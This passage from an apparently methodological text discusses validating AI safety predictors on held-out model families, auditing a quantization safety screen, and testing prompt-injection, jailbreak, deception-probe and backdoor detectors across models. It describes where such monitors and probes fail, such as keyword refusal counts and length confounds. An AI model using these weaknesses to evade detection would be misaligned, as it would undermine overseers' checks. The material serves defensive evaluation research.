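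Larger folds are more likely to contain both safe and unsafe cases, but the result depends on which families share a fold. There are 105 ways to split eight families into pairs, and a team should try several of them. Baygin and colleagues warn that leave-one-group-out scores can vary a lot when groups are few or very different, and larger folds do not eliminate this problem.

The infection test was validated by leaving out one study at a time when there were 18 studies, and with five grouped folds when there were 33 or more. Most collections of safety-tested models have far fewer families than that, so leaving out one family at a time is usually better, unless many of the families have only one outcome.

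### Signs of a faulty fold

AUROC cannot be calculated for a family in which every case is safe, because there are no unsafe cases to rank. The safety reminder never caused Gemma-4-12B to fail a harmless task, so Wang and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC for that outcome. With only a few unsafe cases, the AUROC can be calculated but is too imprecise to be much more useful. Qwen3.6-27B had the persistent unsafe outcome in three of 384 cases, and its AUROC of 0.346 had an interval from 0.070 to 0.742.

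Researchers often get around this by pooling the predictions from all folds before calculating one AUROC. Buturović and colleagues did so because most of their studies lacked at least one of the three diagnoses. But pooling can push a useless predictor's AUROC well below 0.5. Suppose one family has eight unsafe models out of ten, five other families have two out of ten each, and the predictor gives every model the share of unsafe models in its training set. Holding out the first family leaves 10 unsafe models out of 50, a share of 0.20. Holding out any other family leaves 16 out of 50, or 0.32. The models in the least safe family get the lowest risk scores, and the pooled AUROC is 0.30, although the AUROC within each family is 0.5. A pooled AUROC far below 0.5 is a reason to look at the families separately. Wang and colleagues also pooled their predictions, and for one outcome in Mistral-Small-24B,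 with 63 positive cases, features from the middle layer gave an AUROC of 0.340. They gave both classes equal weight in fitting, which removes the simplest form of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

When families differ greatly in size, the number of models left for fitting also varies between rounds. In Messenger's set of 14 models, holding out the nine Llamas and Llama derivatives would leave five models for fitting, while holding out the single Mistral would leave 13. A poor score on the Llamas could then mean that Llamas are hard to predict or that five models are too few for fitting. To find out which, the team can refit the other rounds on five models too and see whether their scores fall by a similar amount.

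Folds can also differ in their share of unsafe cases. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, evaluated their company's detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. They estimated leakage from the gap between results on random and grouped folds, but found that plain grouped folds differed in their share of attacks, which widened the gap. They switched to stratified grouped folds, which keep groups whole while balancing the classes as far as possible. Balancing is easier with 12,111 prompts than with six model families, where a balanced split may not exist.

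Goehausen and Sousa's best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the five folds. They call this tight clustering, and the variation hardly affected the F1 score, which stayed between 98.48 and 98.68 percent. But for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms, a range this wide would be a sign that no single threshold suits every fold. They also chose the final threshold to allow at most 1 percent false alarms on the same held-out predictions they used for the results, so those predictions were bound to meet the limit.

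The held-out family's data enter the fit most easily during scaling. Activations differ greatly in size between models. At the layers where Zolfaghari's probes worked best, the average length of the activation vector was 31 in Llama-3.1-8B and 126 in Gemma-2-9B. Subtracting each family's own mean to correct for this makes the false alarm rate depend on the share of unsafe answers in that family. Suppose that safe answers average 0 on some feature and unsafe answers average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the test answers are unsafe, the mean is 5, so subtracting it moves the two groups to −5 and +5, and a threshold of zero separates them almost perfectly. If only 1 percent are unsafe in actual use, the mean is 0.1, safe answers move to −0.1, and about 46 percent of them are flagged as unsafe. Researchers can detect this fault by changing the share of unsafe answers in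 the test family and checking whether the false alarm rate changes.

A fixed set of harmless inputs is a better reference. In the 29-gene study, Mayhew and colleagues accepted only clinical studies with at least five healthy volunteers. They adjusted each study so that its healthy samples matched those of the others, then applied the same adjustment to its patients' samples. A safety team could likewise run every model on the same few hundred harmless prompts and use the results to scale each model's activations. The team can do this for any new model before using the predictor, so doing it for the held-out family is not leakage.

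As a final check on the whole procedure, the team labels each family safe or unsafe at random, with equal probability, gives all its rows that label, and reruns the code, repeating this many times. Random splits should score well, because the family determines the label, while the grouped procedure should on average do no better than guessing. If the grouped procedure does better than that, information about the test family is reaching the training stage. Shuffling the labels row by row is a weaker check, because rows from the same family no longer share a label. Goehausen and Sousa compared shuffled labels with the detector's existing predictions, without refitting it, which gives a chance-level result whether or not the folds leak.

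## Worked audit of a screen for quantized models

People who run chat models on laptops and phones usually use 4-bit copies. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) showed that a copy that still gives good answers may no longer be safe, and proposed a safety predictor that picks out the copies in need of a full safety test. In cross-validation, the predictor missed none of the dangerous copies, but each fold held out only a single row. The published tables are detailed enough to work out what a stricter split would test.

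### The rows and the danger rule

Each of the 51 rows is one model at one level of precision. The six models come from four families: Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Forty rows are files in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. They range from unquantized FP16 through Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S to Q2_K, where the digit after Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. The other eleven rows are 4-bit copies, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Each model's most precise version is its baseline, which leaves 45 compressed copies for comparison.

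Kadadekar gave every copy the same prompts and measured quality in three ways, including BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. A copy counts as a hidden danger if its quality is at most 2 percentage points below the baseline and its refusal rate has fallen by at least 10 points. Nine copies met both conditions, and a tenth, Mistral at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality condition.

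| Family | Model | Scheme | BERTScore change | Refusal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama | Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama | Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama | Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama | Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
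| Mistral | Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| Phi | Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The list excludes copies that lose both quality and refusals, because an ordinary quality check would catch them. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a project report on the same rows, has several examples, including the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost 47.73 points of refusal and 12.98 points of BERTScore.

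### Correlations that change sign

Kadadekar also computed 36 correlations within each model, each pairing a quality measure with a safety measure. For every pairing, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each model's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six signs would agree in only one pairing out of 32, so chance alone would split about 35 of the 36 pairings. Some individual correlations are harder to dismiss as chance. Between coherence and refusal, Banterhearts found a correlation of +0.77 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.92 for Llama-3.2-3B, each from eight copies. For the larger Qwen it was −0.58, from only five copies. A team that saw falling quality warn of falling safety in one Qwen model could therefore be misled by the next. Kadadekar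 treats the correlations as a rough screen and bases the argument mainly on the dangerous copies.

### How the index works

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that". Kadadekar's predictor, the Refusal Template Stability Index, uses four features of a copy's refusals to measure how much compression disturbs those phrases. The correlations in this table are Banterhearts' figures for 41 of the 45 copies, and the weights follow from them.

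| Feature | Correlation with the change in refusal rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals that start with the most common opening | +0.59 | 0.23 |
| Share of refusal openings that are distinct | −0.81 | 0.32 |
| Entropy of the openings (how evenly refusals are spread over them) | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Average length of a refusal in tokens | −0.70 | 0.27 |

For each feature, the index takes the absolute change from the baseline and rescales it so that the smallest change in the data set is 0 and the largest is 1. It then adds up the four results:

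index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ is a feature's rescaled change and w is its weight, which is proportional to the size of the feature's correlation. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average. Its index was 0.43, which counts as high risk. The high-risk range starts at 0.40, and an index below 0.10 counts as low risk.

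Of the 45 copies, 22 scored at least 0.10 on the index, including all ten dangerous ones. Flagging 22 copies at random would catch all ten only about once in 5,000 attempts, so the index is clearly related to danger among these copies. The share of distinct openings did almost as well on its own. With 22 copies flagged, it caught every dangerous copy except Mistral at Q2_K.

### What leaving out one row leaves in

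To validate the index, Kadadekar left out one copy at a time, recalculated the weights and the rescaling from the other 44, and scored the copy that was left out. The result was the same: ten of ten caught, 23 left as low risk. But dropping one row in 45 hardly changes the weights, and most of the copy's relatives remain in the data. For the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the alternatives look like this:

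| Held out | Copies left for fitting | Other Llama copies among them | Other GPTQ copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one copy | 44 | 15 | 5 |
| All Llama copies | 29 | 0 | 4 |
| All GPTQ copies | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| Both groups | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The four features and the 0.10 cutoff also stayed fixed throughout, although they were chosen using all 45 copies. Kadadekar acknowledges this, calls the index a screen for this data set and "not an externally validated index", and asks anyone who applies it elsewhere to recalibrate it. Messenger acknowledges a similar problem with the activation scanner described earlier. Its original thresholds came from the same 14 models used to test it, so leaving out one model at a time does not fully separate calibration from evaluation. The scanner's passing threshold also ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

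The choice of unit also affects how certain a perfect score looks. Kadadekar gives a lower bound of 0.72 for the share of dangerous copies that the index catches, using the Wilson interval, a standard 95 percent range for a proportion. When every case is a success, the lower bound simplifies to

n / (n + 3.84)

With ten copies, the lower bound is 10/13.84, or 0.72. But the ten copies come from only five models, and five of the copies are Llamas. Counting models gives five successes out of five and a lower bound of 0.57. Counting families gives four out of four and a lower bound of 0.51. These last two figures only illustrate how much the bound depends on the unit of analysis, because nobody drew the models or families at random and the effective sample size depends on how alike the copies are.

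### A rule that reads only the scheme's name

Seven of the ten dangerous copies are AWQ or GPTQ, and the other three are at the two lowest GGUF levels. That suggests a screen that takes much less work, which is to flag every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K copy without checking any answers.

| Screen | Dangerous copies caught | Copies left as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Index, four features | 10 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
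| Scheme name only | 10 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Distinct openings only | 9 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in refusal rate only | 8 of 10 | 22 of 45 |

The scheme-name rule is a new calculation from the published counts, not one of Kadadekar's baselines. It has an unfair advantage, because picking the four names required knowing which copies were dangerous. The rule nearly ties with the index, so the published result can't rule out that the index merely detects the scheme, though the near-tie doesn't show that it does.

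Both screens flag all eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. Among the 34 GGUF copies, the index flags 11 and the scheme-name rule flags 12, and both catch the three dangerous ones. Evidence that the index does more than recognize AWQ and GPTQ therefore depends only on those three copies. Flagging 11 of the 34 at random would catch all three about 3 percent of the time, so catching them is some evidence for the index.

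These are also the three most doubtful labels. The danger rule counts refusals by matching keywords. Banterhearts also had a language model judge the answers, and it found that refusals fell by only 3.64 points for Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S, 3.64 for Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K and 8.43 for Mistral at Q2_K. None of these reaches 10 points. For the five AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama and Phi-2 on the list, the judge still found losses of 22 to 44 points. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, moved none of the ten copies to another category. This is hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures unless the categories depend on the keyword count alone. If the three GGUF copies were removed from the list, a rule that flagged only AWQ and GPTQ would catch all the remaining ones and classify 34 copies as low risk.

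The list omits a borderline case, Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M. This copy lost exactly 10.00 points of refusal and 0.89 points of BERTScore, which meets the rule as Kadadekar states it, and the scheme-name rule would miss it. But the judge counted all of its answers as refusals, so the apparent danger is probably also an artefact of keyword counting.

Software may also explain part of the pattern. The GGUF copies and the baselines ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software. Banterhearts acknowledges that this may contribute to the differences in behaviour. A simple check would be to run the uncompressed models in the software used for AWQ and GPTQ and calculate their index. If they scored above 0.10, the index would at least partly reflect the change of software.

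### The same label on different builds

The name of a quantization scheme is useful as a predictor on a new model only if the scheme affects models in similar ways. Kaya (2026) examined this in November 2026 with three chat models of three to four billion parameters, in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* A 4-bit copy is the original model plus a rounding error in each weight. If refusal depended only on the size of the error, any other error of that size should affect it similarly.

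The default 4-bit copies changed in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, it continued into harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, up from 18.0 percent. These figures come from a judge model, and human labels gave a larger but less precise estimate of the increase. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

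For each of the two affected models, Kaya then replaced the rounding error with six different random errors of the same size. Their average effect on compliance was close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, although individual random errors changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the direction of the estimated changes, and doubling the error made both changes larger. Half of the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the likelihood Llama assigned to ordinary replies. The direction of the change thus depended on the pattern of rounding. Q4_K_M changed neither model's compliance, although for Qwen it used as many bits per weight as another 4-bit format that did. Kaya concludes that each build has to be compared with its own original.

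Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, with different results. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 22.73 and 20.91 points less than the baseline. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change in compliance with jailbreaks (+1.0 points), and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less. The studies used different quantization software and prompts, so their results do not contradict each other, but "GPTQ" evidently covers builds that behave differently. Other 4-bit schemes may be harmless. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) quantized six Qwen3 and Gemma models with NF4, and the share of harmful answers did not rise in any of them. A rule that flagged every 4-bit copy would have sent all six for an unnecessary full test.

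The index may have an advantage over the scheme's name because it uses the build's own answers. This does not establish whether the index's weights and cutoff suit a build from a new family or scheme.

### Holding out families and schemes

Leaving out one family at a time would take four rounds of the nested procedure described earlier. Each round would use only the other three families to set the features, weights, rescaling and cutoff. One reasonable cutoff is the highest one that still flags every dangerous copy in those three families. The 51-row matrix in Kadadekar's reproduction package is enough to do this without new model runs.

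The published tables are enough to run the same test on the scheme-name rule. In each round, the rule flags a scheme if any copy using that scheme in the other three families was dangerous or nearly so.

| Family held out | Copies tested | Dangerous copies tested | Dangerous copies left for fitting | Caught by scheme name | Left as low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 16 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
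| Qwen | 15 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Mistral | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Phi | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The rule catches nine of the ten dangerous copies and classifies 24 copies as low risk. It misses Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S because no other family had a dangerous copy at that level. The index could therefore beat the rule by at most one dangerous copy, so this test is better suited to showing that the index fails than that it outperforms the rule. If the index missed several Llama copies when no Llama was in the training data, its perfect score would have depended on training with other Llama models.

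The index might well pass. In these data, models from the same family sometimes respond differently to quantization. At Q2_K, the keyword count of refusals fell by 56.82 points in the smaller Llama and rose by 16.36 in the larger one. If the effects vary this much within a family, having a model from the same family in the training set may not have helped the index much.

The rescaling is more likely to cause trouble. The largest change in the share of distinct openings, 93.4 points, is in the GPTQ copy of Phi-2. The next largest that Banterhearts lists is 50.4 points, for a Llama. If the Llama's change is the largest left when Phi is held out, the same change in a Phi copy will count for almost twice as much on this feature, and harmless Phi copies could cross the cutoff.

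A new family may also refuse in words that the keywords do not cover. For Mistral's GGUF copies, the keyword program found refusals in 12 to 29 percent of answers, while the judge found them in 83 to 93 percent. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a safety-trained Qwen3 model that began every reply to a harmful prompt with the same formula, explaining that the request was illegal and offering an alternative. Their keyword program counted no refusals. With no recognized refusals, the four features are undefined. This happened when Kadadekar applied the index to published answers from Llama 2 and Vicuna, two different models rather than two versions of one. Vicuna had no refusals, and the calculation returned 0.0, the lowest possible risk, which Kadadekar treats as insufficient data. A team using the index on new families should send any copy with no recognized refusals for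 a full test.

When a quantization scheme is held out, its name gives the index no information, because no training copy has the same label. Holding out GPTQ alone would be too easy a test, since the AWQ copies have the same bit width and also ran outside Ollama. Holding out both leaves 34 GGUF copies for fitting the predictor, only three of them dangerous, and eleven copies for testing it. Banterhearts' averages imply that refusal rates fell by more than 10 points in all eleven, so this round can reveal misses but not false alarms. Holding out Q2_K can reveal both, because refusal rates at that level fell by at least 50 points in two models and by about 12 in two others, but fell by less than 4 in Phi-2 and rose in Llama-3.2-3B.

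The strictest test would hold out a family and a group of schemes together, as when a new model arrives in an untested format. If the test set were the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the two Llamas, this would leave 22 copies for fitting, and only two of those, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K, are on the danger list. Two are too few to set four weights and a cutoff, so this test would need safety results from more families.

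## What tests on held-out families have found

The quantization screen has results from too few model families for the strictest test. Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested predictors on models, providers or architectures absent from the fitting data. Some predictors did worse than a fixed rule, and others did almost as well as on familiar models. Part of this difference comes from how much information each predictor is given about a new model before making a prediction.

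### A rule that knows nothing about the new model

AI agents read text from many places, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared instructions hidden in the output a tool returns with instructions hidden in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. They put identical instructions in one or the other and counted how often the agent carried them out. They tested 13 models from six providers, each on four suites of tasks.

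The models differed sharply in which channel was riskier. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the instructions in 8.8 percent of cases when they came through tool outputs and 74.6 percent when they came through tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9 percent of cases through outputs and 6.8 percent through descriptions. A tester who can check only one channel would therefore want to predict which is riskier for a given model.

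Sakib and colleagues graded each prediction rule by the attack success rate on the channel it picked. The percentages below are these success rates, not accuracies, and a higher one means the rule did better at finding the weak channel.

| Rule for choosing the channel | Attack success on the chosen channel |
|---|---|
| Always tool outputs | 37.5% |
| Always tool descriptions | 31.5% |
| Average of the same provider's other results | 41.7% |
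| Average of other providers' results only | 30.5% |
| The same model's results on the other three suites | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice every time | 46.5% |

When the provider was held out, the rule did worse than both always testing tool outputs and a coin toss, which would average 34.5 percent.

Both 41.7 and 30.5 percent can be reproduced from the published success rates for each model and suite, assuming each rule averages the results it is allowed to see and picks the channel with the higher average. With the provider held out, the rule picks tool outputs for five of the six providers, as the fixed rule does, so both miss that Google's Gemini-3-Flash is more vulnerable through descriptions. The rule does worse than the fixed one only for OpenAI. The eight models from other providers average 37.0 percent on tool outputs and 38.6 percent on descriptions, so the rule picks descriptions for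 all five OpenAI models, four of which are more vulnerable through tool outputs. Without Gemini-3-Flash, tool outputs would have had the higher average and the rule would have matched the fixed one.

The 41.7 percent also depends on Gemini-3-Flash. The same-provider test holds out one model on one suite at a time and keeps that model's results on other suites in the data. Gemini-3-Flash is Google's only model in the study, so Google's "other results" all come from that same model. It alone adds 5.1 points to the fixed rule's score, more than the whole gain of 4.2. For the other five providers together, using the provider's results made the choice slightly worse. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a model's results on other suites help predict its weak channel, but no evidence that results from the provider's other models do.

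Even the benefit of using the model's own past results is uncertain. Sakib and colleagues used them to identify the riskier channel correctly in 76.9 percent of cases, but when they resampled whole models, the 95 percent interval for the gain over always testing tool outputs ran from −1.5 to 18.2 points.

A little direct testing helped more than data from other providers. When the team tried both channels on a single task and chose the one where attacks succeeded more often, attack success on the remaining tasks was 41.3 percent. It rose to 44.1 percent with five trial tasks and 44.7 percent with ten. The held-out-provider rule had no direct test results to use, so it could only return the average of the other models, as the family-average predictor does for an unknown family.

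### A few answers from the new model

The jailbreak predictor from Helm and colleagues combines both kinds of evidence: a map of models tested earlier, and the new model's own answers to a sample of m prompts. The distance between two models is

D = √[(1/m) Σ ‖difference between their response vectors on prompt j‖²]

where the sum runs over the m prompts. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling then gives every model a position in eight dimensions, so that the straight-line distances between positions match D as closely as possible. The final estimate is

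α × (success rate on the sample) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map)

Cross-validation on the training models sets the weight α. On average it was 11 percent with one prompt and 73 percent with 50.

Helm and colleagues randomly split 79 models from at least 20 providers into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. The precision-recall score of 0.94 measures how well the predictor identifies the most susceptible quarter of models. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the predictor flags. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the flagging threshold varies. Random guessing would score about 0.25. With 50 prompts, the map alone scored 0.87, so the 0.94 relies heavily on testing the new model directly.

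Most test models had siblings in the training set, so the baseline to beat is the average of the provider's training models, or the overall average if the provider had none. The combined method matched or beat this baseline with only two prompts. It therefore does more than look up the provider. The second data set supports this. It consists of 100 copies of one Gemma model that differ only in their standing instructions, so provider and family cannot explain why jailbreak success ranged from 22 to 80 percent across them. On these copies, the combined method scored 0.86 with 50 prompts and beat both the map and the sample at every number of prompts.

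Comparing the map with the provider-average baseline does not establish whether the map works on a model without relatives. The average treats all of a provider's models alike, but the map can place a new model next to the sibling it most resembles, so it could beat the average by making better use of siblings. The baseline also groups models by provider, so it misses any relationship between one company's base model and another company's derivative of it.

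Relatives could matter more when there are fewer prompts. Adding the map to the sample lowers the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.049 with five prompts but by only 0.002 with 50. With 50 prompts, removing the relatives could therefore do little harm if α stayed sensible. A test on held-out providers is most needed for small samples, where the method is most attractive. The test would need no new model runs, because the team already has every model's responses. It should also set α without relatives, because a weight tuned on models with relatives would give the map too much influence for a model from a new family.

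### Two ways to use a probe on another model

A probe reads a model's activations, whose coordinates mean different things in different models. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) made the activations comparable with the anchor method that Bakker and Louizos also use, and tested whether a deception probe fitted on one model could detect lies in another.

1. Give every model the same 48 neutral prompts, the anchors, and record its activations about two thirds of the way through its layers.
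2. Record the activations for each input to be classified at the same relative depth, and calculate their cosine similarity to each of the 48 anchors.
3. Rescale each of these 48 numbers within each model to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression on one model's numbers and apply it unchanged to another's.

Every model now yields 48 numbers, whatever the size of its activation vectors. Cosines depend only on angles, so they stay the same if one model's coordinates are a rotation of another's. Suppose model A places an anchor at (1, 0) and an input at (0.6, 0.8), while model B, rotated by a quarter turn, places them at (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). A probe that reads the first coordinate of the input gets 0.6 from A and −0.8 from B, but the cosine with the anchor is 0.6 in both. The method still assumes that different models arrange the same inputs at similar angles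 to one another.

Nyoma used one small model from each of three families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts honestly, and then falsely under a role-play instruction. Across the six pairs of training and test families, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. In a harder test, the set-up that produced the lies also changed between training and testing, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse, and the mean fell to 0.821.

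These figures may partly reflect prompt length, because an instruction to lie makes a prompt longer and a probe could score well by detecting that. Nyoma therefore padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer collapsed or reversed in pairs that included Phi-3. From Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler changed Phi-3's activations much more than the other models', so Nyoma could not tell whether the probe had relied on length or the padding itself had disrupted the probe.

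The Phi-3 results also show the limits of testing only three families. Each model takes part in four of the six pairs, so one unusual model affects two thirds of the results. Because each family has only one model, differences between families can't be distinguished from differences between individual models. After the length control, the clear evidence for transfer comes from a single pair of families. This shows that a deception probe can work on another family, but it isn't enough to estimate how often one would work on a fourth.

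The rescaling in step 3 could also make an alarm threshold from the experiment unreliable in actual use. It uses the mean over the test model's own answers, half of which were lies. If lies were rarer in actual use, the mean would shift, and so would every score. AUROC does not measure this problem because it is not calculated at a fixed threshold.

Another option is to leave the probe in its original model and run the new model's answers through that model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They used five models from four families: two Llamas, a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral. For each model, they used its own answers to train a probe together with small added matrices that adjust the model's internal processing. They then tested the probe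 on answers from all five models.

A probe's AUROC on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Of the 20 cross-model combinations, 18 were between families. Probes in larger models did better, and every probe detected errors more easily in smaller models' answers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge needed to recognize that a larger one is right.

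This is a different kind of transfer from the one in *Rift*. The probe doesn't use the new model's activations, so the mismatch of coordinates does not arise, and the method can check even a closed model that gives users only text. But someone has to run a second model over every answer, which removes much of the compute savings that probes offer. The method also can't use evidence that exists only inside the model that wrote the answer, such as a sign that the model represented the statement as false.

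The agreement between models may come partly from the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search labeled the invented details for all five models. In a check on texts with planted errors, it caught 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. If its mistakes follow a pattern, probes could learn that pattern from one model's labels and score higher on another model whose labels share it.

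Obeso and colleagues also found that a Mistral probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own. This result may be more useful for new releases, because the developer of a new model could run existing labelled texts through the model and fit a new probe to the resulting activations. Doing so avoids transferring probe weights and collecting new labels, which is the expensive part.

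### Backdoor detectors on unfamiliar architectures

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers can test backdoor detectors on many more models than the studies above used, because small image classifiers take little compute to train. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used 16,896 of these classifiers.

Yang and colleagues trained two earlier detectors, MNTD and ULPs, and their own, ARCGEN, on classifiers with three architectures, then tested them on those architectures and three others. Each detector sends a fixed set of learned queries to a classifier and uses the outputs to predict whether it has a backdoor. The table gives each detector's AUROC on traffic-sign classifiers with a simple type of trigger.

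| Architecture | Used in training | MNTD | ULPs | ARCGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

On new architectures, MNTD is barely better than guessing. A test on new models of the three architectures it was trained on would not have shown this.

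ARCGEN does better because its training directly discourages the family shortcut. A small network first transforms the classifier's outputs into features. A second network is trained to identify the architecture from those features, while the first is trained to prevent this and still separate backdoored models from clean ones. The training also makes the features similar for models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. Without these two objectives, the AUROC on MobileNetV2 fell from 0.94 to 0.59. But the method needs many examples. Yang and colleagues made 256 backdoored classifiers and 256 clean ones for each training architecture, which would be too expensive with families of large language models.

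They also trained the detector on eight different sets of two to four architectures. None of the sets included EfficientNetB0, and the results for it depended strongly on whether the set included MobileNetV2. The two sets without MobileNetV2 gave AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.62, and the six sets with it gave 0.73 to 0.90. EfficientNet is built mainly from a type of block introduced in MobileNetV2, so those six sets contained an architecture closely related to the "unseen" one. A larger set was not always better. Training on MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18 gave the AUROC of 0.90, and adding the simple CNN lowered it to 0.73.

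*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that ran a long competition between backdoor detectors. Each round had its own collection of models. To test whether detectors had become too specialized, the evaluators ran those submitted to three image-classification rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 on the models from the other two rounds. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly on the other rounds' models. For example, one team's third-round entries did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's entries did better on other rounds' models with each successive round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of models by then.

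The evaluators also compared detectors' scores on three sets of models from the last of these rounds: training models, test models behind a public leaderboard, and a further holdout set. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the other two sets, a sign of overfitting. They did not do clearly better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the leaderboard. Keeping models secret prevents teams from tuning to them, but the holdout models still came from the same round as the others. A detector could therefore pass this check and still fail on another round's models, as several did.

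### New data as a separate test

Holding out model families does not test a predictor on new kinds of data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed the data. Working mainly with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers built a probe from the difference between the average activations for acceptable and unacceptable texts, using about ten labelled pairs from each data set. Four of their data sets cover compliance with laws and professional rules, and seven cover general safety, such as toxic language and harmful requests.

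| Data used to fit the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same data set as the test | 0.849 |
| The ten other data sets | 0.728 |
| Compliance data only, tested on safety data | 0.55 |
| Safety data only, tested on compliance data | 0.48 |

The pattern resembles the one for model families. Leaving out one data set still leaves several of the same kind in training, and performance drops to chance only when the whole kind is missing. The probe's average of 0.728 is weak evidence that it detects anything deep in the model, because a classifier that only counts words had the same average. Thresholds carried over to new data sets worse than rankings did. With a fixed threshold from other data sets, the false alarm rate reached 77 to 94 percent.

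A study that gives every model the same benchmark prompts cannot detect this failure, no matter how carefully it separates the families. The held-out family's activations or writing style are new, but the predictor has already seen prompts of the same kind.

New models and new data can also do more damage together than the separate effects would suggest. Yang and colleagues trained ARCGEN on image classifiers for ten types of object, then tested it on classifiers for the same ten types and for ten others. Averaging their published AUROCs for one type of trigger gives:

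| | Same object types | New object types |
|---|---|---|
| Three training architectures | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Five new architectures | 0.86 | 0.78 |

New object types lowered the detector's AUROC by about 0.015 on familiar architectures and by 0.083 on new ones. Measuring the two changes separately and adding the losses would predict an AUROC of about 0.85 for both together, but the detector achieved only 0.78. This favours the stricter design described earlier, in which each test cell contains a new family and a new group of prompts.

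### Why some predictors transfer better

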